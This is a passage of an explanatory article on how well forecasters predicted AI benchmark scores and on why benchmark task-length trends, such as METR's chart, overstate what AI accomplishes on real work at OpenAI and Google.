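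Forecasters have become better at predicting benchmark scores. According to Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best result was 40.7 percent. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where models reached 82 percent instead of the expected 62 percent. The same forecasters were less accurate about how people would respond to AI. They underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

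### Benchmark trends and real work

A trend in test scores may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares METR's chart of task lengths with data from inside OpenAI and Google. METR measures a task's length by how long a person would take to do it. On its software benchmark, the length of the tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026. On work that the companies' own staff gave to AI, the 80 percent level was about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmark scores were 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

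Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, but an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Benchmarks also tend to use tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work includes vague requests and faulty tools. Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for some of those problems.

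If task lengths double every four to seven months, a constant 33-fold gap would delay useful abilities by 20 months to three years without slowing the trend. Naam argues that the gap is also widening, because the tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. Five months is a short record, and staff may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down its success rate even if its ability kept rising. Still, these figures directly measure work that people wanted done, so they are strong evidence against reading the benchmark chart as a schedule for automation.

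Benchmarks can also fail to measure a change that matters a great deal to users. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, a million people signed up within a week, but standard test scores barely changed.
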